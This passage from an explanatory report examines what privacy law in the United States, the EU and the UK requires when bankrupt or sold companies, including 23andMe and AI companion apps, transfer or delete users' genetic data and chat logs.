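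Texas also pointed to its statute, which gives people a property right in their DNA results and "exclusive control" over them. Walsh replied that a person exercises that control by acting, for example by deleting her account, not by waiting for the company to ask her permission. This puts the burden on the customer, and Walsh conceded that some people would be unable to use the right because they had lost their passwords, ignored their email or died.

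#### Why he did not require consent anyway

Walsh accepted that Richards's proposal would give customers strong protection. But he thought the sale would change little for them, because TTAM would keep the same staff, services and privacy policy. He also doubted that anyone would ask customers for consent, because if he required it, 23andMe would probably switch to the Plan Toggle, which did not require consent and could cost around $20 million. Customers would then also lose the extra privacy terms TTAM had offered, which did not apply under that plan.

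Walsh feared that TTAM might withdraw or lower its price if the court required customers' consent. Wojcicki had testified that the customers in California and Texas alone equaled about three years of growth. Many of the largest creditors were themselves customers affected by the breach, and they had few other sources of compensation. The states had argued that earlier versions of the contracts required the buyer to complete the purchase even if the court required consent, but Walsh pointed to clauses in TTAM's contract that could have allowed it to withdraw.

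His prediction was probably right, but an ombudsman's recommendation has little power when the seller has another legal route to the same buyer. A chatbot company could use a similar plan if its main bidder wanted the whole business, but the plan would be much less useful to a bidder who wanted only the conversations.

### The terms and the deletions

TTAM agreed to keep the privacy policy that was in force when 23andMe went bankrupt. It also made several new commitments:

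- customers could delete their data or leave the research programme "in perpetuity";
- TTAM would obey privacy laws even where they exempted non-profits;
- it would not share personal information with insurance companies;
- it accepted limits on any future merger, bankruptcy or sale of the data;
- it would pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring.

It also planned to set up an independent privacy advisory board within 90 days of the purchase. The limits on a future sale matter because the second owner of a database can fail too, and most earlier settlements dealt only with the first buyer. Other parts of the privacy policy are easier to change. Before the auction, Guerrini and McGuire warned in *The 23andMe Bankruptcy* that a buyer could rewrite the policy after the sale, subject to consumer-protection and privacy laws.

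About 1.9 million customers, or roughly one in eight, had deleted their accounts by the time of the hearing. The highest opt-out rate Bradley found in earlier sales was 1.8%, even though opting out is a smaller step than deleting an account. Deletion is permanent, ends customers' access to the service, and can't remove their data from completed research.

Publicity probably explains much of the customer reaction. As soon as 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, news sites and state officials told customers to delete their data and showed them how. The company did not begin notifying all current and former customers until 11 June. A small companion app could go bankrupt without such coverage, and its users would then be less likely to react.

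### What the ombudsman changed

The table compares Richards's main recommendations with what happened.

| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Get each customer's consent before the transfer | Walsh refused |
| Or let the buyer hold the data but not use it without consent | Walsh refused |
| Or at least notify customers directly and explain deletion | 23andMe sent a notice in June and agreed to email current customers again before closing |
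| Keep the existing policy and the right to leave research | TTAM agreed |
| Use data only in ways consistent with customers' best interests | Walsh refused, because no one could supervise or enforce it |
| Protect the data of dead customers | Walsh left it to TTAM |

Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs* describes the ruling as a rejection of the ombudsman's recommendations. That is correct on consent, but Walsh also noted that TTAM's concessions had made some of Richards's proposals unnecessary. TTAM's final contract, which listed its privacy commitments, appeared two days after Richards's report.

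The timing suggests that Richards had some influence, but others were also pressing for these terms. From the beginning, 23andMe had required bidders to follow its privacy policy, and Ferguson had asked for the same thing in March. The states had demanded that TTAM give up its non-profit exemptions two days before Richards filed his report. They could also threaten TTAM with months of litigation, which an ombudsman can't do. Richards probably strengthened the states' position by giving the judge a detailed and independent account of the problem.

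That account was much better than the hurried reports Bradley had criticised as "privacy theater". Walsh praised it at the hearing for "marshaling the facts" and used it throughout his opinion. He also mentioned the only other bankruptcy sale of genetic data he knew of, by the testing company Invitae in 2024. No one in that case objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman, so the court didn't have to consider the questions Richards raised.

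### Appeals, claims and a bill in Congress

California appealed and tried to stop the sale from closing in the meantime, because bankruptcy law usually protects a completed sale to a good-faith buyer from being undone on appeal. Walsh refused to pause the sale. He said the appeal was "likely to fail" and that Californians could still delete their data, according to Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025).

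A federal district judge, Matthew Schelp, allowed a short delay but then also ruled against the state. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reported that he doubted whether California had standing to appeal. The Eighth Circuit appeals court also denied an emergency request, and the last pause expired on 12 July. TTAM completed the purchase that month. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025), California dropped its appeal in August, so no higher court reviewed Walsh's interpretation of the consent laws.

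The old company, renamed Chrome Holding, still faced the claims over the 2023 breach. State and other government bodies had demanded about $100 billion. In a July 2026 motion, the Plan Administration Trust (2026), which is winding up the company, proposed to settle with 42 of them for $18 million. The settlement would not release the buyer, now called 23andMe Research Institute, from any claims.

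California did not join the settlement and sued separately in May 2026. Walsh ruled in July that the state could not seek money from Chrome Holding, though it could ask for other remedies. Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026) reported that by then he had authorised $46.75 million in payments to customers over the breach.

The bankruptcy also prompted a Senate bill, the Don't Sell My DNA Act, from Republicans John Cornyn and Chuck Grassley and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would add genetic information to the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information, according to Fox News. According to PolicyRisk, people would have to receive written notice and give written consent before a bankrupt company could sell, lease or use their genetic data. The company would have to delete any data it did not sell. As of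 PolicyRisk's August 2026 listing, the bill had not advanced beyond its introduction.

If Congress had passed this bill before 2025, 23andMe would probably have needed the consent that Richards recommended, at least for the transfer to Newco. But the bill covers only genetic information, so Dana, the invented user of Harbour, would still have only a doubtful claim to protection for the message about medication and dying.

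## What American and European privacy statutes require of a new owner

In the 23andMe case, Judge Walsh ruled that a bankrupt company must still obey state privacy laws when it sells customer data. That protects chatbot users only if those laws restrict transfers of data to a new owner, and the main American ones exempt such transfers. California limits the sale of personal data but doesn't count a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale. Washington makes a similar exception for health data, on stricter terms. European law has no such exception, so a company needs a legal ground to pass chat logs to another company, even if it is selling its whole business.

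### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents tell a company not to sell their personal information. It defines a sale as almost any transfer to a third party for money or something else of value, but excludes transfers that are part of a merger, acquisition, bankruptcy or similar deal. This exclusion, reprinted in the California Legislature's *CA SB435* with the Act's other existing definitions, applies if the buyer takes control of "all or part of the business" and uses the information consistently with the rest of the Act.

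A user who has opted out of sales therefore can't stop Harbour, the invented companion app, from passing her chats to a company that buys the whole app. The Act's stricter rule for children doesn't prevent this either, because the transfer isn't a sale. That rule requires a company to get active permission before selling the data of someone it knows is under 16, and the permission must come from a parent if the child is under 13.

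If Harbour sold only its chat logs to an AI developer, the exception would probably not apply, because the developer wouldn't take control of any part of the business. Harbour would then have to leave out the logs of anyone who had opted out, and of any child under 16 whose logs it didn't have permission to sell. It might try to avoid these limits by removing names, since the Act doesn't cover deidentified information, but the text of a chat often identifies its author anyway.

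#### Changing how old chats are used

A new owner may want to use old chats in a way the seller had ruled out, such as to target advertising. If the new use is "materially inconsistent with the promises made at the time of collection", the owner must notify users beforehand. The notice must be prominent enough for them to exercise their choices easily.

This paragraph of the Act doesn't mention consent, but it states that it does not authorize "material, retroactive privacy policy changes" that would break California's law on unfair and deceptive practices. An owner that sends a proper notice and then applies a new policy to old chats could still be sued under that law. The FTC took a similar position on Gateway Learning's old customer data and demanded opt-in consent.

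The words "at the time of collection" help long-standing users because a company can't avoid this rule by rewriting its policy shortly before a sale. Walsh reads the Bankruptcy Code's special limit as allowing a company to avoid it that way.

#### The rights that continue

Until 2025, the Act did not specify whether an opt-out survived a change of owner. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in *AB 1824* (2024) that people shouldn't have to monitor mergers and opt out again after each one. Since 1 January 2025, a new owner has had to honour opt-outs made under the previous owner, according to Mayer Brown's *M&A Transactions and AB 1824* (2025).

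The amended section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, requires a buyer to follow directions that a consumer gave the old company "made pursuant to this subdivision". That subdivision covers only opt-outs from selling data or sharing it for targeted advertising. A request to limit the use of sensitive information comes under a different section, so a buyer could claim that the consumer has to make it again.

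The Act's other rights apply to any company it covers, including a buyer. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, a guide for consumers, explains that people can ask a company to show them the specific information it holds about them, correct it or delete it. They can also limit the use of sensitive information, which includes anything about their health, sex life or sexual orientation, to purposes such as providing the service they requested. A contract can't take these rights away. The company has 45 days to answer a request to see the data and can extend this to 90.

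The right to deletion covers only information that the chatbot company collected *from* the user, such as her messages. A risk score or personality profile that the company's software inferred is also personal information, so she can ask to see it, but she may not be able to have it deleted. A buyer might even argue that it need not delete the messages because it collected them from the seller. The wording doesn't rule this out, but the argument is weak because the exception for mergers depends on the buyer using the data consistently with the Act.

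#### Companies outside the Act

The Act covers for-profit businesses in California that meet at least one of three tests: they have annual revenue above about $25 million; they buy, sell or share the data of 100,000 or more residents or households; or they earn half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. Seewa AI, which had nearly 400 users, is far too small. A sale can therefore give users rights under the Act if the buyer is large enough to be covered. It can also end those rights if the buyer is a non-profit, as the states feared with TTAM.

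For most violations, users depend on the attorney general or the California Privacy Protection Agency to act. They can sue only over certain data breaches, for up to $750 per incident or their actual losses.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health information that medical privacy law leaves out. The Act covers "consumer health data". *RCW 19.373.010* defines this as personal information that can reasonably be linked to someone, even if only by an IP address, and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition includes symptoms, medication, gender-affirming care and health information that software infers from other data.

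If Dana, the invented Harbour user, lived in Washington, the Act would cover her message about medication and dying, which the Bankruptcy Code's definition may leave out. It would also cover a note labelling her a suicide risk. It would not cover her message about Chris, because the Act protects information about seeking or obtaining sexual health services, and an affair isn't a health service.

The Act applies to any legal entity that does business in Washington or targets consumers there. It sets no minimum size and does not exempt non-profits, so even a companion site run by one person must comply.

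#### How the Act treats a sale of the company

The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.373 RCW* (2023) generally bars anyone from selling health data, or offering to sell it, without the consumer's signed authorisation. The authorisation must name the buyer, explain what the buyer will do with the data, and expire after a year. The company can't refuse to serve people who won't sign. A closing app that advertised its chat logs separately, as Toysmart advertised its customer list before its bankruptcy, could violate the authorisation requirement even before it found a buyer.

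Washington's law, like California's, doesn't count a transfer in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy as a sale. Washington's exception is broader in one way, because the buyer only has to take control of part of the company's "assets", while California's Act refers to the "business". A company that bought only the database could argue that the exception covers its purchase.

The exception is also stricter because it requires the buyer to comply with the Act's "requirements and obligations", including those on collecting health data. The Act defines "collect" to include buying, receiving and retaining data, so the buyer must either have the user's consent or show that it needs the data to provide something the user "has requested from such regulated entity".

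If a buyer keeps Harbour running and a user logs in the next day, she is asking the new owner for the service, and the new owner needs her old chats to continue the conversation. But an AI developer that bought only the logs would need consent from Harbour's users, because none of them has asked it for anything.

The harder case is a user who stopped opening the app two years ago. She requested the service only from the old owner, so the Act, read literally, requires the new owner to get her consent before keeping her health messages. The new owner would reply that it has taken the old one's place, as Commissioner Thompson argued in Toysmart. A court might well agree, since the legislature wrote the exception to let companies merge without contacting every customer. Walsh found unwritten exceptions in the genetic privacy laws for much the same reason. But a user or an attorney general could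 still argue for the literal reading, which would protect the people least likely to notice a sale.

A new owner also needs consent to use health data for a purpose not disclosed in its health privacy policy. Agreeing to general terms of use or closing a pop-up doesn't count as consent. This rule protects a user's health messages much better than California's notice requirement.

#### Bidders who don't buy

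Some business-transfer clauses, such as OpenAI's, also cover disclosure to possible buyers. But Washington's exception covers only a third party that takes control of the assets, which a losing bidder never does. The Act defines sharing to include giving someone access, so showing a losing bidder readable health chats would ordinarily require users' separate consent.

The company could show bidders deidentified data instead, but removing names from the chats may not be enough. The company would have to make sure that nobody could reasonably link the data to a person, and require bidders by contract not to try.

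#### Deletion and lawsuits

People covered by the Act can see their health data and a list of the companies that have received it. They can also have the data deleted, including from backups, which a company may take up to six months to clear. The company must forward the request to everyone it shared the data with, and they must delete it too. This rule has a gap, because the Act doesn't count a qualifying transfer to a buyer as sharing. If Harbour sold its app and kept a copy of the logs, it might not have to tell the buyer about a later deletion request, so the user would be wise to write to both companies.

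A violation of the Act automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. Both the attorney general and individuals can enforce that law, but individuals must show an injury to their "business or property". That might include the money a subscriber paid for months of service she could no longer safely use, but probably not a user's shame that a stranger read her free chats.

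### Federal laws on health and children

The privacy rules under the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. Protection depends on who holds the record. A sentence about suicidal thoughts is protected in a psychologist's notes but usually not in a companion app's database. Calling a character "therapist" doesn't make the app's owner a healthcare provider. The vendor Usercentrics describes Washington's Act as extending comparable protection to apps and websites outside HIPAA.

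HIPAA could apply if a hospital or insurer offered a chatbot to its patients, because the developer would then be handling their data as a contractor. Patients still could not veto a new owner, since the rules let a medical practice transfer its records without their authorisation when it sells itself to another provider that HIPAA covers. They are protected because the new owner has the same duty of confidentiality. Most buyers of a companion app would not have that duty.

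Children under 13 have stronger protection. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the FTC used against Toysmart, requires services directed at them to get parents' permission before collecting personal information (Consumer Federation of America, 2023). It also covers general services whose operators know that a particular user is under 13.

Unlike the California and Washington laws, the FTC's rules under COPPA have no exception for mergers. They require a company to get parental consent before it discloses a child's identifiable information, and again before it materially changes practices that a parent has approved. An asset sale gives the data to a different company, so the seller apparently needs consent that covers the transfer, and without it should leave the child's chats out of the sale. Amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 also prohibit keeping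 children's data indefinitely, which makes it harder to keep old chats to sell later.

Many companion apps prohibit users under 13 and can claim not to know that some are younger than they say, which weakens COPPA. The Act doesn't protect users who are 13 or older. Parents can ask to see or delete a younger child's data, but they can't sue under the Act and must rely on the FTC or a state attorney general to enforce it.

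### State chatbot laws

Several states have passed laws specifically about chatbots, mostly after reports of users harming themselves. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares these three laws, which require companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a person, respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and protect minors from sexual content. Washington and Oregon also limit techniques for keeping minors in the app. The comparison mentions no restriction on who may acquire the chat logs.

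A buyer that keeps the app running must still meet the safety duties in these laws. Users in California and Oregon can sue for $1,000 per violation. A buyer that wants only the logs has none of these duties because it doesn't operate a chatbot.

Other states' laws vary more. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* had listed 16 enacted laws by late August. Its table has a category for limits on collecting or sharing data but none for mergers, bankruptcies or changes of owner. Some of the laws take effect later than the West Coast ones, such as Nebraska's, which starts on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

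Utah's HB 452 comes closest to a rule on transfers. It prohibits suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' messages, with some exceptions. A Utah court might treat transferring a database to a buyer as selling or sharing, in which case the seller would need to qualify for an exception. But the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, so it might not cover an app marketed as a friend or lover.

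Some of the bills that Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) surveyed in March would go further and ban the sale of chat logs outright. A federal bill by Representative Valerie Foushee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), would ban such sales nationally, require companies to delete most logs after five years, and let users sue for up to $10,000 per violation of its privacy rules.

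The five-year limit on keeping chat logs might protect users of a failing company more reliably than the ban on selling them. A deletion deadline reduces how much data any buyer can get, but a ban on sales does little in a bankruptcy if it exempts corporate deals, as the California and Washington privacy laws do.

### Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use personal data. The GDPR can apply to an American app that offers its service to people in the EU. When a buyer buys the controller's shares, the controller remains the same company and no data moves to anyone else, so users don't have to consent to the sale.

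That changes if the new parent company wants the data for itself. Passing the data to the parent is a separate disclosure to another company, which the Hamburg and British authorities objected to in WhatsApp's case.

An asset sale replaces the controller. The seller discloses personal data to a different company, and both companies need a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. One possible ground is that the buyer needs the data to perform a contract it has taken over from the seller. Another is "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own.

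#### The Bavarian fine and the German resolution

In July 2015, three years before the GDPR applied, Bavaria's data protection authority announced that it had fined the seller and the buyer of an online shop five-figure sums each. The seller had passed on customers' email addresses in an asset sale without getting their consent or giving them a chance to object. The authority held the seller responsible for disclosing the addresses and the buyer for collecting them.

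The case involved only email addresses, which are much less sensitive than chats. The buyer was also punished, a possibility David Vladeck of the FTC had suggested in the XY Magazine case. A buyer that could be fined has a reason to check the data before paying for it, which is useful when the seller is about to close and has little money left to lose.

Germany's federal and state data protection authorities published a joint resolution on asset deals on 11 September 2024, replacing their guidance of May 2019. According to a press release from their conference, the DSK (2024), customer data may be the only asset when someone takes over a small trader's business. The resolution mainly addresses small traders, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the same principles apply to companies.

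The resolution treats each stage of a deal separately. Morgan Lewis' *German Data Protection Authorities on Asset Deals* (2024) reports that the authorities accept the sharing of individual records during negotiations only in specific cases. A bidder for a companion app should therefore expect to see statistics about the chats before the deal, but not the chats themselves. The resolution isn't binding, but regulators often follow it, including some outside Germany, so a company that ignored it would need a good argument for doing so.

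#### Why intimate chats need explicit consent

Chat logs raise a further problem because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation unless one of a few exceptions applies. Legitimate interests and the performance of a contract aren't among them. For a commercial companion app, the only realistic exception is usually the user's explicit consent. The German authorities' 2019 resolution stated that sellers could transfer sensitive customer data only with informed consent.

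Harbour's users agreed to let it store such chats, but that consent doesn't extend to whichever company buys the database. Consent has to be specific and informed, and under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, a company that wants to rely on someone's consent should have been named when the person gave it. A business-transfer clause in a long policy is a poor substitute for such consent.

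The seller could also try to separate the sensitive messages from the harmless ones. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. A long companion log will almost always contain one, so the ruling would protect Dana's whole log, unlike a piece-by-piece reading of the US Bankruptcy Code's definition.

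Requiring explicit consent could make a European database nearly worthless to a buyer if most users ignore the request. For users, this is the purpose of the rule, but it is harder on someone who wants to keep her companion and misses the email, because the buyer can't lawfully receive her old conversations.

#### British guidance

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the special protection for data about health and sex life. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives shorter and less prescriptive advice than the German authorities do. The ICO's *Data sharing advice* covers mergers, acquisitions and insolvency together. The seller should establish what data it is transferring, why it holds the data and its legal ground for sharing, and record its decisions. The seller must also tell people about the change and remind them of their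 rights.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office accepts that a company going out of business may need to pass its data to another company. It asks the old company to tell people as soon as possible, and the new one to consider contacting them about how it will use their data. The advice doesn't set a notice period or require consent for ordinary data. The law itself would still normally require explicit consent to transfer a companion app's chats, which don't count as ordinary data.

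### One sale and three users

Suppose Harbour sells its app, brand and chat logs to Lantern, an invented chatbot company that will keep the app running. Lantern also wants to train a new AI model on the old chats, which Harbour's policy had always ruled out. Both companies are large enough for California's Act to apply, and neither is bankrupt.

Maria lives in California, Tom in Washington and Lena in Germany. Each has sent Harbour two messages like Dana's, one about stopping medication and thinking about dying, and one about an affair. The table shows what each of them can demand before and after closing, the day Lantern takes over.

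| User | Before closing | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, California | Harbour must give her a copy of her messages or delete them if she asks. She can't stop the transfer | Lantern must notify her before using her messages for training. She can ask it for a copy or deletion |
| Tom, Washington | Harbour must give him a copy of the health message or delete it if he asks. He probably can't stop the transfer | Lantern needs his consent to train on the health message. He can ask it for a copy or deletion |
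| Lena, Germany | Harbour needs her explicit consent to transfer either message. She can also ask for a copy or deletion | If she agreed to the transfer, Lantern still needs her explicit consent for training. She can withdraw her consent at any time |

The differences are greatest if all three ignore every email. Maria's messages go to Lantern, which can argue that its notice allowed it to train on them, though California's law on unfair practices might still prevent that. Tom's messages go to Lantern too, but it can't train on the one about his medication. The one about his affair falls outside Washington's health data law, so he would have to rely on the FTC or the state's general consumer-protection law. Lena's messages have to stay with Harbour, which must delete them once it has no lawful reason to keep them.

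Lantern might find it too expensive to separate health messages from the rest among millions of messages from Washington users. Leaving all of those users' logs out of its training data would be safer, and would incidentally protect Tom's message about the affair.

Timing could weaken all of these rights. Harbour has 45 days to answer a request from Tom, a similar period for Maria and normally a month for Lena, and it can extend each deadline. If Lantern takes control three weeks after the announcement, Harbour could still be considering Maria's deletion request when it hands over her chats. California's 2025 amendment keeps her opt-outs in force under the new owner but doesn't mention pending deletion requests, so she should repeat the request to Lantern.

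They would also have different remedies if Lantern trained its model without telling anyone. Maria could complain to the attorney general or the state privacy agency but couldn't sue under the privacy act. Tom could sue if he had lost money or property. Lena could complain to a German data protection authority, which can fine both companies. She could also claim compensation for any distress she could prove.

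If Lantern bought Harbour's shares instead, Harbour would remain responsible for the chats, and there would be no transfer for Lena to refuse. She could refuse if Lantern asked Harbour for a copy of the database. Harbour would still need consent to train a model on her messages or on Tom's health message, because a change of shareholders doesn't change why they wrote them.

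## AI companions and wearables that closed or were bought privately

AI companions usually close or change owners without a court case, so no judge or ombudsman reviews the company's plan for chat logs, and users depend on what the company tells them. The terms varied widely across five products that closed or changed owners between 2023 and 2025 and a mass closure of companion characters in China in 2026.

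Soulmate, a romantic companion app with a few thousand active users, closed in September 2023 after its parent company changed hands, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, ran out of money in 2024 when its lead investor withdrew, and explained the consequences to parents in its *Closing FAQs*. In 2025, the mental health chatbot Woebot closed (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025), as did the AI "friend and companion" Dot (Perez and Zeff, *Personalized AI companion app Dot is shutting down*, 2025).

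In December 2025, Meta bought Limitless, which sold a pendant that records and transcribes its wearer's conversations. Dan Siroker, its co-founder, set out the terms for customers in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* (2025). In China, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both removed their companion features when a rule against AI services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect on 15 July 2026.

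| Product | Time users had | Export | Promise about deletion | Holder of the log afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soulmate | A week | No tool reported | None reported | Not reported |
| Moxie | Probably days | Not mentioned in the notice | Deletion when Embodied dissolved, but transfer to any buyer | Unknown; the robot's new owner says it received no data |
| Woebot | About two months | Yes | To anonymise account data after 31 July 2025 | Apparently Woebot Health |
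| Dot | 30 days | Yes | None in the published extract | Unknown after its maker wound down |
| Limitless | 14 days in seven countries and regions, at least a year elsewhere | Yes | Automatic in those seven places, on request elsewhere | Limitless, under Meta |
| Doubao's characters | Three months | Screenshots or shared text | Permanent deletion on 15 October 2026 | ByteDance, until deletion |

### Notice and export

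Embodied's terms of service allowed it to end the service without notice, and it described the few days it gave as a courtesy. California and Washington give companies 45 days to answer a request for data, so users who asked Soulmate or Embodied for a copy after getting a week or less of notice could still have been waiting when the service ended. An export button avoids this problem, and Dot had one in its settings, labelled "Request your data".

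Doubao gave its users more time to save their chats but poorer tools for doing so. According to *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, ByteDance advised people to take screenshots or share the text. One woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend. If ten messages fit on a screen, saving them all would take over 3,500 screenshots. Qwen's users got no extra time, because Alibaba ended the feature on the day the rule took effect.

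An export can also be less complete than it sounds. In its privacy policy, Woebot Health (2022) promised anyone who asked for their data a file of "what you've said to Woebot", which may mean only the user's half of the conversation. New Computer, Dot's maker, offered "all of your data". According to the industry site AI Engineer, Dot kept structured memories of each user and took signals of emotion from their voices, so the export should have included both. But the published extract from New Computer's notice did not list the file's contents.

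People who save their chats often give them to another company. After Soulmate announced its closure, a user named Mike Hepp questioned his companion, Sam, so that he could recreate her in Kindroid, another companion app. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chinese users tried to upload old chats to other services for the same reason. The second company then holds the same secrets under its own privacy policy, and it may also be sold or closed. Exporting chats helps users keep a record, but it doesn't delete the original and may leave another copy with a second company.

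### What the companies promised to delete

Embodied told parents it would securely delete all personal data "upon dissolution". But it also told them that if someone bought the company or its services, the data would go to the new owner, which would decide how to use it under its own privacy policy. This gave parents less protection than the Toysmart terms, which would have bound a buyer to the seller's policy.

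A new company, Moxie Robots, acquired the rights to the robot and a limited number of unsold units. In a copy of its FAQ hosted away from its official site, the company tells existing owners that their data has "NOT been transferred" and that Moxie won't remember their child. It also disclaims liability for any terms that customers had agreed with Embodied. If the FAQ is accurate, the buyer relaunched the product without the old conversations, so a companion business can apparently be worth buying without its logs. But Moxie Robots can speak only for what it received, and it is unknown whether Embodied destroyed its own copy.

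That copy could have been substantial, since according to Embodied's *Children's Privacy Statement*, the company kept transcripts of what children said to Moxie for up to 18 months and used them to improve its AI. It deleted the audio once it had a transcript, and it could not link a transcript to a particular user. Parents therefore needed either the Moxie app or a recovery key to find and delete their child's transcripts, and the app was due to stop working when the service closed. A parent who did not delete them in the few days before the closure, and had no one left at Embodied to contact, probably lost any practical way to do so. Under the 18-month limit, even the last transcripts should have been deleted by mid-2026, if someone kept the deletion process running after the staff left.

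Woebot Health made unusually strong privacy promises while its app was running. Its founder, Alison Darcy, wrote that the company chose to treat all user data as protected health information, even when the law didn't require it. In its 2022 policy, the company also promised never to share transcripts without consent, "even de-identified". But at closure, according to a second-hand report by HLTH, it pledged to anonymise "all account data" rather than delete it.

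The 2022 policy used "account data" for details such as email addresses, passwords and birthdates, and listed conversations separately. If that pledge used the term in the same way, the company could have kept the transcripts and removed only the details attached to them. The experiments by Lermen, Wen and their colleagues suggest that this might do little to protect the identity of someone who had described their job and town. If the pledge also covered the transcripts, the company would have had to edit the text itself. In either case, the company might tell a former user who later asked for deletion that it could no longer identify their messages.

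The reports on Doubao are similarly ambiguous. Sixth Tone reported that the content would be permanently deleted at the October deadline. 爱范儿 wrote that users could no longer view or recover the content in Doubao after that date, which would still be true if ByteDance kept a copy that only its staff could open.

In a brief notice, New Computer acknowledged that many users would lose "a friend, confidante, and companion", gave them time to say goodbye and explained how to download their data. The part that Perez and Zeff quoted did not include a date for deleting the company's copy.

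In August 2025, the health technology company Abridge closed a consumer app that held users' recordings. Its notice was clearer, with a separate date for each step: the app would stop on 18 August, users could ask for exports until 31 December, and the company would permanently delete all data by 30 January 2026. Abridge was continuing its other business, so it still had a support team to answer requests, unlike Embodied, which had run out of money.

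### Logs that passed to a new owner

Meta's purchase of Limitless looks like a share sale. The Limitless privacy policy, updated on the day of the announcement, still names Limitless AI, Inc. as the company responsible for customers' data. The recordings therefore stayed with that company, and Meta acquired control of it.

Siroker told customers they had to agree to the updated policy to keep using the pendant. The policy allows Limitless to disclose information to others in its corporate group to develop "products and services across our corporate group". Because that group now includes Meta, the clause appears to let Meta use the recordings to improve its own products. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

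Under another clause, if Limitless is sold, the policy in force when it collected the information continues to govern its use. This protection is stronger than the transfer clauses of most chatbot companies, and it matches the FTC's position on changed promises. A recording from early 2025 should therefore stay under the earlier policy, while one from 2026 falls under the new one. To enforce the difference, Limitless would have to track which policy applied to each recording.

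Customers in Brazil, China, the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom lost the service immediately. They had until 19 December 2025 to download their data, after which Limitless would permanently delete their accounts. Siroker did not explain why the company left these places. A customer in Germany who ignored every email should therefore have had her recordings deleted, while Limitless could keep those of an American customer who did the same. Siroker assured people who stopped using the pendant that their data would "remain safe", which did not commit Limitless to deleting it.

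Limitless promised to support existing customers through the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. The original announcement set no date for deleting the remaining recordings. The recordings also contain the voices of people who never bought a pendant, because the policy makes the wearer responsible for informing others and getting their consent. Those people have no account through which to export or delete anything.

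Much less is known about Soulmate. Al-Sibai reported that its parent company had been sold and that the app was closing, apparently for business reasons, but did not name the buyer or say what happened to the conversations. If the buyer acquired the company itself, the logs would have stayed with that company under its new owner, even though users could no longer open them.

### Copies that deletion may miss

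Even if Harbour, the invented companion app, closes and erases its live database on the day it promised, Dana's message about Chris may still exist elsewhere.

The first place to look is Harbour's backups. Companies regularly copy their databases to recover from faults or attacks, and erasing a message from the live system doesn't remove it from earlier copies. Most companies let old backups expire on a schedule. Washington's health data law allows up to six months to clear them, and a company that closes before then needs someone to finish the deletion.

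Harbour probably rents its servers from a cloud provider, as Woebot Health did from Amazon Web Services. The provider may be unable to read what it stores. Embodied, for example, stated that its cloud provider had no access to children's transcripts. But the data is still on the provider's equipment, and somebody at Harbour has to order its deletion or close the account.

AI suppliers can also hold copies of users' conversations. Many chatbot companies don't run their own model, so they send each message to an outside company to generate the reply. Limitless sends recordings or transcripts to outside AI providers to transcribe and summarise them, and Dot used a supplier called Hume to measure emotion in users' voices. How long suppliers keep this material depends on their contracts, which users normally can't see. Harbour can ask a supplier to delete Dana's messages, but erasing its own database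 doesn't delete the supplier's copy.

A company that expects a lawsuit or investigation must also preserve relevant evidence, including logs it would otherwise delete. This duty is known as a legal hold. If the family of a Harbour user sued over his death, Harbour would have to keep his conversations. It might also have to keep those of many other users if the case concerned how the chatbot usually responded to talk of suicide. Both Woebot Health and Limitless reserved the right to preserve data for legal reasons. A failing company is quite likely to face lawsuits, so a promise to delete everything on closing may conflict with a legal hold.

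A promise to delete logs may not extend to AI models trained on them. Embodied's promise covered personal data but did not mention the AI it had improved with children's speech.

### Recovering deleted conversations from a phone

Comeaux and colleagues examined six companion apps with over 25 million combined downloads, and also tested what remained on a user's device after deletion. They used an emulated Google Pixel 8 phone with access to files that Android normally hides. After chatting with the bots, they deleted messages, conversations and accounts where the app allowed it, then copied the phone's storage and searched for what was left.

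| App | What the researchers deleted | What they could still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | The account | Complete conversations, from crash logs |
| Linky.AI | A conversation | The original conversation, from the app's database |
| Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI | Conversations, then all app data | Deleted conversations, from a database journal |
| Kindroid | The account | No conversations |
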